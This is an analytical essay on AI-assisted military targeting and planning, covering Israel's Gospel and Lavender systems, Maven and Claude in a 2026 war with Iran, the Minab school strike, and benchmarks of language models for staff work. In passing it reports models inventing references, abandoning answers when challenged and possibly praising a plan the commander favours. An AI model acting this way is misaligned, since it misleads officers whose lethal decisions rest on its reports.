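Israel acknowledges Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings to attack. In November 2023 the military's spokesperson said it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army's AI-based target centre produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of 2021, whereas staff had once created 50 a year in Gaza. The military reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the new war, about three times the daily rate of 2021. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) put the number of targets attacked above 22,000 by mid-December and reported the military's claim that Gospel reduced civilian casualties.

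Lavender, which marks people instead of buildings, is much less well documented. Abraham's *Lavender* (2024) draws on anonymous interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The score depended on how closely a person's data resembled that of known members. Anyone who scored high enough became a potential target, and a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when the person went home. Four of the six said the list of potential targets reached about 37,000 names at one point.

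The IDF, Israel's military, replied that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied that the names in it were approved targets, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

This denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of the military's data science and AI centre gave in 2023, before the war. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a copy of Abraham's original English report, says the officer described software that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The officer also stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that Israel had such software, but not of how staff used it after 7 October. The Guardian's article on Lavender adds little confirmation because it relied on the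 same six officers. As RUSI pointed out, outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

### The 90% sample

According to the officers, the army allowed sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. After that, the officers said, they had to treat Lavender's output much like an order, without looking at the intelligence behind it.

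If this account is right, the commanders had better test evidence than most users of military AI, because the sample was random, fairly large and drawn from the war the tool was being used in. Suppose staff checked 300 names and 270 were correct. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy would then run from 86% to 93%. At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants, with a range of roughly 2,600 to 5,100. No public figure shows how many of those people the military attacked, so these numbers are not estimates of deaths.

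The real number of errors may have been higher. Before the war, American and Israeli officials estimated that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members, according to *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), a Guardian article reprinted by the AI Incident Database. If 90% of 37,000 names were correct, the list would have contained 33,300 militants, more than the highest estimate. Even if Lavender had identified all of 30,000 members, only 81% of the names would have been right. This is a good reason to doubt that the 90% figure applied to the list at its longest, though it isn't proof, because the estimates may have been too low and Lavender was also used to identify members of Islamic Jihad.

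The checkers counted a target as correct if they found a link to Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many civilians there. One officer said the army at times defined a Hamas operative so broadly that the software flagged police officers and civil defence workers. A person who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. Software trained this way could correctly identify someone who met the army's definition of an operative but was still a civilian under the law of war.

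### Twenty seconds to check a name

The senior officer who described the 20-second checks told Abraham that he did dozens a day, only to make sure that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, and staff could usually tell a target's sex from a voice recording.

This check could catch only a small share of the errors. The same officer said most errors happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. If one in five wrongly marked people were women, and the check caught all of them, the share of correct names would rise from 90% to about 92%.

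Another officer defended the practice, saying that for a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". He thought only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time. That makes sense as a way to ration staff, but by these accounts the army did the least checking on the targets that required the most certainty under the reliance threshold. If the harm from a mistake is 19, as in the launcher example, the identification has to be at least 95% certain when the strike is worth 1, for a junior militant, but only 66% certain when it is worth 10, for a senior commander. A list with 90% accuracy would be good enough for the senior target but not for the junior one.

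The officer also said there was no time in war to build a case against every target. In 37 days, a hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names. An hour may be too little, and those analysts would have had other work. But the army decided how many people to list, and a shorter list would have left more time for each name.

One user of Lavender said of doubtful cases that "you know that statistically it's fine". This reasoning has some merit, because commanders have to act on probabilities and would never attack anything if they demanded certainty. But a sample showing that about one name in ten is wrong cannot establish that this error rate is acceptable.

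### Who decided how likely was likely enough?

Lavender ranked people, but someone had to choose the score above which a person became a target. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the head of the AI centre said in the 2023 lecture. The senior officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and superiors shouted at the staff to produce more names.

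Lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores, so if the scores are at all informative, a larger share of the added people will be civilians. In an invented example, a list of 20,000 names is 90% accurate, and a lower threshold adds 17,000 names, of which only half are correct. The list now has 37,000 names and 10,500 errors, but an officer who still relied on the 90% figure would expect 3,700. A commander who changes the threshold therefore needs to check a new sample, preferably drawn only from the added names. Abraham's sources described a check before the general approval, but did not describe a new one each time the threshold changed.

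Officers below the top command made some of these decisions. One fairly junior officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. If so, he decided in one day how readily the army would rely on AI for those people.

### Limits on civilian deaths

Two of the officers said that in the first weeks they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a low-ranking militant. The army reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in attacks on each of a few senior commanders. The limit for low-ranking militants rose and fell, and at one point was as low as five. A source who spoke to +972 Magazine described a general order called "Collateral Damage 5", which allowed staff to act on every target file with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths. The IDF rejects this account too, saying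 that it assesses the expected advantage and civilian harm separately for each target and doesn't approve strikes by category.

If the officers are right, these limits probably affected civilian deaths more than Lavender's error rate did. Suppose the military attacks 1,000 homes using a list that is 90% accurate, and each attack kills the man on the list and an average of five bystanders. About 5,100 civilians die, including 100 men whom Lavender wrongly marked. With a perfectly accurate list, the military would not have attacked those 100 men's homes, but 4,500 bystanders would still have died in the other 900, so only about 12% of the civilian deaths would have been prevented.

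The Cipher Brief published a fair objection that a higher limit doesn't mean every attack killed that many people, and that commanders cancelled or suspended many proposed strikes. The average number of bystanders killed per attack may have been well below five. But even if it was one, a perfect target list would have prevented only 18% of civilian deaths.

Software also estimated how many civilians were in a house. According to Abraham, it reduced the number of people who had lived there before the war by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. A house with ten residents in a half-empty area therefore counted as having five. Such an estimate can be right on average but wrong for every house, for example if half the houses are empty and the others still hold ten people each. Under a limit of five, staff could have approved attacks on every house. One source recalled bombing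 a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

A correctly identified militant might also have left before the strike. In one case, officers learned that a man was at home at eight in the evening, and the air force bombed the house at three in the morning. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, but two other families were in the building. If an identification is 90% likely to be right and the man is 80% likely still to be at home, the attack has a 72% chance of hitting a militant.

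In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked whether a strike had killed its target and how many civilians it had killed. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this check to save time when AI had marked a low-ranking target. The army therefore lost its best chance to find out whether the 90% accuracy figure still held. Human Rights Watch (2024) later concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

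The replica experiments with Israeli personnel don't refute these accounts, because the participants were free to reject a recommendation.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven Smart System. The count had reached 5,500 by 11 March, according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It reached about 13,000 after 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day, though O'Connor dates that total to "the one-month mark". Five people familiar with the matter told the Post that the Israeli military was also using Maven.

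Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort information and decide faster. Unnamed officials have described what some of the tools did. Anthropic's language model Claude was used with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly, according to The New York Times (2026). Maven also brought intelligence together and ranked possible targets. Cooper said that people always make the final decision to shoot. No public evidence contradicts him, but his statement leaves out how long those people had, what they looked at and how often they refused.

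Staff had chosen many of the first targets before the war, so the rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long they had to check each one. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) to Hegseth refers to "preselected lists of targets" used in the initial strikes. The headquarters may have had weeks or months to review those targets. Staff probably had less time later in the campaign, when they had to replace the targets they had used up.

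### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh, an elementary school for girls in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

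Counts of the dead differ, but in all of them most were children. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 and found grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Livingstone cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 deaths, while Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults. Since 168 is the total in one count and the number of children in another, somebody may have misread it.

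#### What the inquiry has and hasn't established

The American military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school, a US official told the Associated Press for an article The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in July. A preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, according to Michigan Public (2026). Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed further study.

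Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November. The public's knowledge of the causes therefore comes from leaks and from journalists' work with satellite images and witnesses.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause of the attack. In March, two sources told Reuters (2026) that old targeting data might explain it, and later reports support this. Kaine's letter cites officials who said that Defense Intelligence Agency data showed the building as part of a military base. The New York Times reported that the agency had long given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles, which could help explain why nobody had corrected the record. But according to reporting cited in Kaine's letter,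 one analyst raised doubts about the building as early as 2019, and The Decoder reported that the targeting staff missed a note saying the site was a school.

Three sources told CNN that officers had also, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

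In September, Bloomberg reported on the unreleased review, citing officials involved in it. They blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Hegseth had earlier made deep cuts to a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg report, but its headline greatly overstates it, since AI was one of four causes the officials gave and the Pentagon has published nothing. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

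#### What part did AI play?

The companies don't accept that their products caused the strike. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, but Amodei's uncertainty is believable because Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude. General David Petraeus, who led Central Command until 2010, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if that were confirmed, it would not settle much, because a person can approve a target without checking it.

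If Maven did recommend the school, the software may have copied a false entry from the agency's database into a ranked list. It would then have worked as designed, and staff working from a paper list could have made the same mistake. Maven's measured accuracy at recognising objects would hardly matter, because nobody has reported that it misread a picture. Alternatively, the staff may have skipped a check because they assumed the software had already done it, which would be a clear case of automation bias.

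The ignored alerts complicate the charge of over-reliance. If the CNN sources are right, the software correctly warned that the intelligence was old, and people disregarded the warning. The officers would have relied too much on the software's list of targets and too little on its warnings. The case somewhat resembles that of USS Vincennes, whose crew didn't look at the airliner's correct altitude on their screens.

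The available reports do not establish whether the United States would have attacked the school without AI. The full inquiry might establish this if it records who last looked at the building, what Maven showed them and whether they saw the alert.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike illustrates their concern, whatever part AI played in it, because requiring approval does not help if the person giving it sees only a false record.

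### What a large number of targets does to checking

The more targets there are, the less time reviewers have for each one. A headquarters with 20 reviewers, each working ten hours a day, could spend four hours on each target if there were 50 a day. At 340 a day, the average in Iran, it would have 35 minutes for each, and at 1,000 it would have 12. If two people had to examine every target, those times would halve. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing intelligence is already "exceedingly small".

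Shortening a review also limits what an analyst can check. With four hours, an analyst can ask for a new satellite image, call the person who wrote the original database entry and find out when anyone last confirmed it. Twelve minutes is only enough to read the file and see whether it is complete and consistent, and a file can pass that check even when the database wrongly lists a school as a naval building.

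For this reason, adding reviewers may help much less than a commander expects. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and four people review each target. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of the errors, the chance that any wrong target gets past all four is about 3%. But if the errors come from a database that all four consult, all 20 may get through, and a fifth reviewer using the same database would not stop them.

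An error in a shared record can also disable the other safeguards. If a record lists a school as a military building, an estimate based on it will show few civilians or none, so the attack will stay below the level that requires approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. Nobody has published the estimate for Minab, so it isn't known whether this happened there. Feldstein makes a similar point about software, which now combines so much of the intelligence that a single design flaw can cause very large problems.

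#### When there are more targets than bombs

A long list of targets ought to make commanders more selective. According to +972 Magazine, a senior Israeli official said AI had allowed the military to produce targets faster than it attacked them. If an aircraft can attack only one of several targets, the commander loses very little by rejecting a doubtful one, because the aircraft can go to a better one. The commander should then compare the doubtful target with the next one on the list rather than with not attacking at all, which raises the standard it has to meet.

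In Gaza, by contrast, the surplus seems to have meant that no single target received much thought, whether or not the staff attacked it. One officer told Abraham that staff did not care if a strike fell through, because they immediately moved on to the next target and there were "another 36,000 waiting". Another source told +972 Magazine that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. A reviewer judged that way gains nothing by rejecting a name, even when the military has plenty of others.

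The surplus did not always last. If commanders want a steady number of strikes and good targets run short, they have to accept worse ones or let the number fall. The Israeli officers described lowering the threshold. O'Connor's sources said Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House in July that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". There is no evidence that Central Command lowered its standards in response, and telling political leaders that the list is running out is a much better way to deal with a shortage.

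### Would people have done better without AI?

People made terrible targeting mistakes long before they had AI tools. O'Connor compares Minab with the Vincennes. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". That fits what reportedly happened at Minab, and it would fit many earlier attacks too.

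A writer at Outside the Beltway thought 90% was a remarkably good rate for identifying militants and suspected that American forces in Iraq, Afghanistan and Yemen had been wrong considerably more often. He offered no data, but he may be right, since neither Israel nor the United States has published an error rate for targets that people chose by hand. In earlier wars, Israeli officers reportedly went through a long process to establish that someone was a senior militant and then locate him. That process was probably more accurate than Lavender with a 20-second check, but officers used it on only a few dozen people, so its accuracy with 37,000 is unknown.

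The better argument for AI is that it could give people more time to check targets. Suppose a target file takes four hours to prepare by hand and one hour to check. A staff with 200 working hours a day can handle 40 targets. If software cuts preparation to half an hour, the commander can choose how to use the time saved.

| Choice | Targets per day | Checking time for each |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 40 | 1 hour |
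| Same number of targets | 40 | 4.5 hours |
| Same checking time | 133 | 1 hour |
| Shorter checks | 333 | 6 minutes |

The software is equally good in the last three rows, and only the commander's priorities differ. The officers' accounts of Gaza resemble the last row, and RUSI concluded that the Israeli military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. In the Iran campaign, reports that officers ignored alerts out of expediency suggest similar priorities, but they concern one terrible case out of 13,000 targets, and nobody has published a review of the rest.

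A commander who preferred the second row would need few people to catch an error like the one at Minab. Spending ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets against a recent satellite image and a public map would take about 167 hours, or roughly two working days for ten analysts. Software could do some of this checking. According to The Decoder, targeting experts hope that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for human review. That would work only if the map was correct and somebody acted on the flag, and officers reportedly failed to act on the alerts they already had.

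Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk was failing to check the answer afterwards, regardless of whether a person or a machine had made the decision. Without such checks, he said, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He added that armed forces rarely ask developers for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them.

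## When can staffs rely on language models for intelligence and planning?

A language model's forecast is harder to check than a label on a drone image. An analyst who doubts the label "launcher" can send another drone to look, but an officer who doubts a forecast that the enemy will attack on Thursday has to decide before Thursday whether to act on it. If no attack comes, it may still be unclear whether the forecast was right, because the enemy may have called off the attack after seeing the defenders prepare.

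In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), a research director at the US Army War College, borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as what an enemy commander intends, has no answer anyone can look up. Validation scores and past accuracy suit puzzles, but Pfaff argues that they help least with plans, predictions and judgements of intent. A plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and a plan that worked may have rested on a false pattern in the data.

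Pfaff would therefore judge how well the whole team of people and software fits its surroundings. The team should see what matters and present it clearly, form plausible explanations of it, and revise those explanations when events contradict them.

### Can a staff measure fit?

In *Fighting with Data* (2026), Pfaff proposes 13 measures of fit. Some are ordinary reliability measures under another name. To judge how well software spots unusual enemy behaviour, for example, a staff would combine its precision with the share of real anomalies it finds, which requires knowing which anomalies were real. Other measures are opinions, such as officers' scores for how well a hypothesis explains the evidence. Pfaff concedes that one measure, the value of a hypothesis as a guide to action, may be subjective because it depends on the commander's own threshold. Pfaff also concedes that nobody can fully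 assess a decision until it has been carried out. The staff would score everything again in each planning cycle and track how the scores change.

Language models write plausible, coherent text whether or not it is true, so high scores for plausibility and coherence are weak evidence that an explanation is correct. A good enemy feint would also produce high scores, because it is meant to make the wrong explanation fit what the defenders can see. The scores might keep rising until the attack came from another direction. To show that fit is worth measuring, researchers would have to find that teams with high scores later make better decisions than teams with low ones.

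Pfaff's distinction also makes some forecasts look harder to test than they are. US intelligence analysts use "likely" for a chance of 55% to 80%. If a staff records 50 forecasts that something is "likely" within three days, 28 to 40 should come true, allowing for chance. If only 15 do, the forecasts are poor, regardless of who or what wrote them. This method works for events that happen often enough to count, such as river crossings and rocket attacks, but not for choosing between two campaign plans. For that choice, Pfaff's questions can prompt useful debate among the staff, but they aren't measurements.

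### Which tasks can somebody check?

In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026) lists uses for language models at nearly every step of American joint planning, from summarising orders to simulating the enemy's moves. These uses differ greatly in how much effort it takes to check the output.

| Task | What an error looks like | What a check involves |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents | A reference to a report that doesn't exist, or a relevant report missing | Open the reference; repeat the search in other words |
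| Translating | A lost "not", or a confused name | Have a linguist read the sentences that matter |
| Summarising reports | A missing caveat, or a guess stated as fact | Compare the summary with the originals |
| Drafting orders | A wrong time, unit or map reference, or a missing restriction | Compare the draft with the commander's decision, line by line |
| Estimating enemy intent | A convincing story that leaves out a better one | Look for signs that would tell the explanations apart |
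| Recommending targets | An old or false record turned into a confident case for attack | Confirm what is there now from evidence outside the model |

Officers can catch an invented report in seconds by trying to open it, but a report the model left out is much harder to catch because nothing on the page shows that it is missing.

### Four models sit an officers' examination

The best-known military test of language models provides little evidence about most of these tasks. For *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave four models a mock version of the college's oral examination for senior officers. In February and March 2026, three panels of examiners asked each model two or three of the year's official questions aloud, then followed up as they would with a student. They marked each model on how well it combined course concepts, thought strategically and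 communicated.

| Model | Average (maximum 4.33) | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | A |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | B+ |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | B+ |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | B+ |

All four models passed without having seen the course materials. ChatGPT's pass was slightly generous, because its lowest category score was a B− and a student needs at least a B in every category. Only eight examiners took part, and they all knew they were marking AI. Boyce and colleagues report that Claude's lead was very unlikely to be luck. But its 16 marks came from three panels, and an examiner who liked an answer probably raised all the marks for it, so the evidence is weaker than 16 separate tests would be. All four companies have since released newer models.

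A headquarters can learn more from the models' mistakes than from their grades. ChatGPT made up a reference to the college's curriculum and described an outdated procurement process as current. Gemini gave the wrong name for the joint forces' main warfighting concept. The examiners caught these errors because they teach the subjects, but a tired captain might have missed them.

The models also changed their answers when examiners challenged them. Asking a model "are you sure?" is therefore a poor check. If it backs down whether or not it was right, the officer can't use the change to judge which answer is correct. A model may well also praise a plan if the commander hints at preferring it.

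An oral examination mainly tests knowledge of theories, history and doctrine. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) tests similar knowledge with about 3,600 questions drawn from American doctrine and defence news. Such tests can help a staff choose a model for questions about doctrine, but they can't show whether it will summarise the morning's reports correctly.

### What models leave out

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) is a test much closer to staff work. It gave 20 models the documents a planning staff might receive in ten invented crises. Each model had to write a mission analysis, the brief in which a staff sets out the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts had listed 1,257 points to grade. Most were things a sound brief should contain, and the rest were specific mistakes it should avoid.

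The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the required points right. Across all models, briefs included 58% of the points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those that a planner had to infer. The models did best at repeating the limits on what the force may do (72%) and worst at working out what the commander still needs to know before deciding (31%).

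In one crisis, a document named seven governments that had offered help. Claude Opus 5 cited the right paragraph three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners". An officer who checked the references would have found them all correct. Another brief by the same model on the same crisis named all seven, so a staff could run the task several times and look for points that appear in only some of the briefs. It could also raise the word limit. Without the limit of 3,000 words, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by about 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its briefs became three times as long, which gives the staff more to read.

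Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, so nobody knows whether a human staff would have done better. They note that a team needs a week or more to write one. The grading standard is also somewhat uncertain, because four planners who graded the same 190 points split evenly on 26 of them.

#### Do current models invent facts?

*MA-Bench* could have missed invented facts, because its grading software compared the briefs with the experts' list without access to the source documents. A model that made up a bridge or a battalion would have lost no credit unless that error was one of the 157 mistakes on the list. The finding that only 1.6% of the missed points involved incorrect or unsupported content therefore doesn't show how often models invent facts.

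Briefs averaged about four of the listed mistakes each, and in the section for known facts, models made the listed mistake 44% of the time. Typically, they presented an unconfirmed report as fact, or a tentative judgement about who was behind an attack as certain. These errors are harder to spot than pure inventions because the report exists and is cited correctly.

*MA-Bench* therefore doesn't establish how often models invent facts, and the War College examination was far too small to estimate the rate. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI for analysing public information, finds that research in this field rarely includes standard tests for invented content or evaluations by human analysts. A headquarters can estimate the rate itself by checking 100 claims from recent summaries against their sources. If none are invented,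 the true rate is probably below 3%. Even at 3%, a daily summary with 40 claims would contain about one invented claim.

#### Orders are easier to check than analysis

Once the commander has chosen a plan, an officer can check a language model's draft of the order against that decision and see whether the model has given the wrong hour for the attack or left out the ban on firing near a hospital. Before the commander decides, the staff has no decision to check the model's output against. The same model may therefore be safe to use for writing up a plan but risky for deciding what the problem is, even if it makes as many mistakes in one task as in the other.

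### How smooth text affects the reader

Readers may check well-written text less carefully than they should. Wharton business school research described in Defense One found that people who used language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. Researchers at Princeton found that a popular chatbot's usual way of responding made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Trained analysts may resist this better than most people, but they also have more to read and less time.

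Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who worked on a related paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Defense One that AI-written text removes signals about who the author is. Intelligence officers use those signals. They may know that one patrol leader exaggerates and another reports only what he has seen himself. If a model rewrites 60 reports in the same calm style, a rumour and a confirmed sighting can look equally reliable.

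### Standards for sources and confidence

Intelligence agencies had to deal with overconfident writing long before they had language models. After the 11 September attacks and the failures over weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed a law requiring standards for analysis, drawing on the findings of two commissions (Belfer Center, 2024). The standards date from 2007, and the director of national intelligence last reapproved them in June 2023, according to the government web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

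*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and consider other explanations. It also distinguishes likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, which depends on the evidence behind the estimate. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that the chance of an attack is about even. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, and NIU, the intelligence agencies' university, reports that senior readers were confused when they did.

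Language models can easily imitate this vocabulary. The words "high confidence" in a model's summary may come from the original report, or the model may have added them because such phrases are common in intelligence writing. The standards require confidence to rest on the sources and the reasoning, so an analyst needs to read the sources before signing the statement. A summary that changes "likely" to "will" also presents a 55% to 80% chance as a certainty.

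Under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agencies must normally tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, and must keep that data traceable to its inputs as far as practicable. Staff must be able to challenge and reject the AI's recommendations, and they remain accountable for the result. A notice that AI helped write a summary is useful, but it doesn't show where the summary left out a caveat from its source. ODNI's directives govern intelligence agencies, so they may not cover a brigade's operations staff using a model to draft a plan.

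### One lost caveat

Suppose a commander has to decide whether to move a reserve force to a northern bridge. The staff puts the chance of an enemy crossing there tonight at 20%. Then a report arrives: "A single source, whose earlier reports nobody has confirmed, says that a brigade will cross at the northern bridge tonight." A language model shortens this in the evening summary to "A brigade will cross at the northern bridge tonight."

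How far the estimate should move depends on how much more often such a report would appear if the crossing were really planned than if it were not. Call this ratio *L*. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × *L*.

A chance of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An untested source might report a crossing twice as often when one is planned as when none is, so *L* is 2 and the odds rise to 0.5, a chance of 33%. A well-confirmed report might have an *L* of 12, which would raise the odds from 0.25 to 3 and the chance to 75%. A commander who moves the reserve whenever the chance is above 50% would therefore move it if the caveat that the source is untested were left out, but not if it were included.

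The error can grow if the same source repeats the claim an hour later and the model summarises that report the same way. A commander who treats the two as separate, well-confirmed reports will multiply the odds by 12 again and reach 97%. If the repetition adds no information, the chance is still 33%.

Reading the original takes a minute and would have prevented this, but reading all 60 would use up the time the summary saved. The staff could open the originals for the few claims that might change a decision, and a random sample of the rest to see how often the summaries are wrong. If the model distorts one report in five, the staff has an 89% chance of finding at least one distortion in ten random checks. If it distorts one in 100, ten checks will usually find none. The checks would catch a warning that the summary left out only if the report containing it was in the sample.

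### Enemy intent

A staff can't look up an enemy's intentions, but it can often test a guess about them by looking for what should follow if the guess is right. In Pfaff's example, armoured vehicles spread unusually far apart in a valley may be a feint, or they may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences or a headquarters. A headquarters would probably give off radio signals and attract supply vehicles, so the staff can look for both. In its standards, ODNI likewise asks analysts to name the signs that would change their judgement.

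Language models can help by suggesting explanations that nobody on the staff has thought of. A bad suggestion does little harm if the staff only uses it to decide where to look, so even a model that is right one time in four may be worth consulting. The danger is that officers consider only the explanations the model suggests. In one War College war game, which Boyce and colleagues mention, an AI system failed to point planners towards Taiwan, a critical factor, because Taiwan was missing from the scenario data. Officers who write down their own explanations first are less likely to overlook something the model has left out.

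The evidence does not support moving a division just because a model ranks one explanation as the most probable. The commander needs other grounds, such as confirming signs that the staff has looked for and found.

### Recommending targets

A target recommendation mixes claims that people can check with forecasts they can't, and a language model can put both into one persuasive paragraph. For example, recent images or intercepts may show whether a building is a command post today, but the claim that destroying it will slow the enemy down is a forecast.

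*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models notice legal limits when they recommend military action. It used 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with problems such as human shields and protected buildings. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, stayed within the law in 92% of the cases where it could have broken it. Three small models that can run on a laptop did so in 31% to 39%, and compressing them to save memory made them much worse. Units that expect to lose their link to a distant server may have to rely on such small models. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) also found large differences among the 21 models it tested on the law of war and the rules of engagement.

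Li and colleagues chose difficult cases, so the 8% is not an error rate for ordinary targets. The results may also make the models look somewhat better than they are, because three of the nine helped to grade the answers. Newer models may well do better. The most useful finding is that the models violated legal limits mainly because they failed to notice that the limits applied. If a model never mentions a school, an officer who reads only its reasoning will miss the school too, so the officer has to check the location against the no-strike list and a recent image.

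The three commercial models in *WARBENCH* refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, and in *MA-Bench* a safety filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs. A refusal can be a serious nuisance during an operation, but at least the staff notices it.

A staff can reasonably use a language model to collect the documents for a target file, provided that someone reads them. The staff should not count the model's argument as additional evidence, because the argument is based on the same records. If a database still lists a school as a naval building, as reportedly happened before the strike on Minab, the model may use that error to write a persuasive case for attacking the school.

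## What can a commander do to make reliance fit the risk?

A unit can collect much of the missing test evidence itself, and it can limit how people use a tool until it has that evidence. Suppose that in October a brigade faces missile launchers hidden among farms and small woods. It has just received an image recognition model that draws boxes around possible launchers in drone video, but the supplier's accuracy figures come from a desert.

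### Write down what the tool may do

Before anyone uses the model, the commander signs a page listing the permitted tasks and conditions. Analysts may use the model's boxes to decide where a drone looks next, but only by day, over open farmland, and with the current cameras and software version. They may not nominate targets from the boxes or treat an empty screen as evidence that a road is safe. The permission lapses when snow falls or a new version arrives. These limits are easier to agree on in October than in December, when the staff may have come to depend on the model.

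Probasco and colleagues argue that a clearly defined scope makes a tool easier to test and harder to misuse. One example is software that only works out which ground a sniper can see from a given spot. They worry more about language models sold as all-purpose "battle buddies", because operators will probably try them on tasks nobody has tested. An analyst who likes the launcher detector and starts using it to look for tanks creates the same danger on a smaller scale.

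A written list of where a model is forbidden takes a few hours to write. The model might have worked well in some of those places, such as woods, and that loss is hard to see. The best evidence for accepting it is an Air Force targeting program that failed when testers changed its input. But the list only helps with changes that somebody thought of.

### Run it beside the analysts

For two weeks the model processes the same video as the analysts, but they can't see the boxes it draws and nobody acts on them. Two other analysts then replay the video slowly and use later reports to settle what each vehicle was. They conclude that the first analysts found 44 launchers and the model found 48, with 36 on both lists, for a total of 56 different launchers.

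The overlap also gives an estimate of how many launchers both missed. The model found 36 of the analysts' 44, or 82%. If it did equally well on the launchers the analysts missed, its 48 are about 82% of the total, which is

44 × 48 / 36 ≈ 59.

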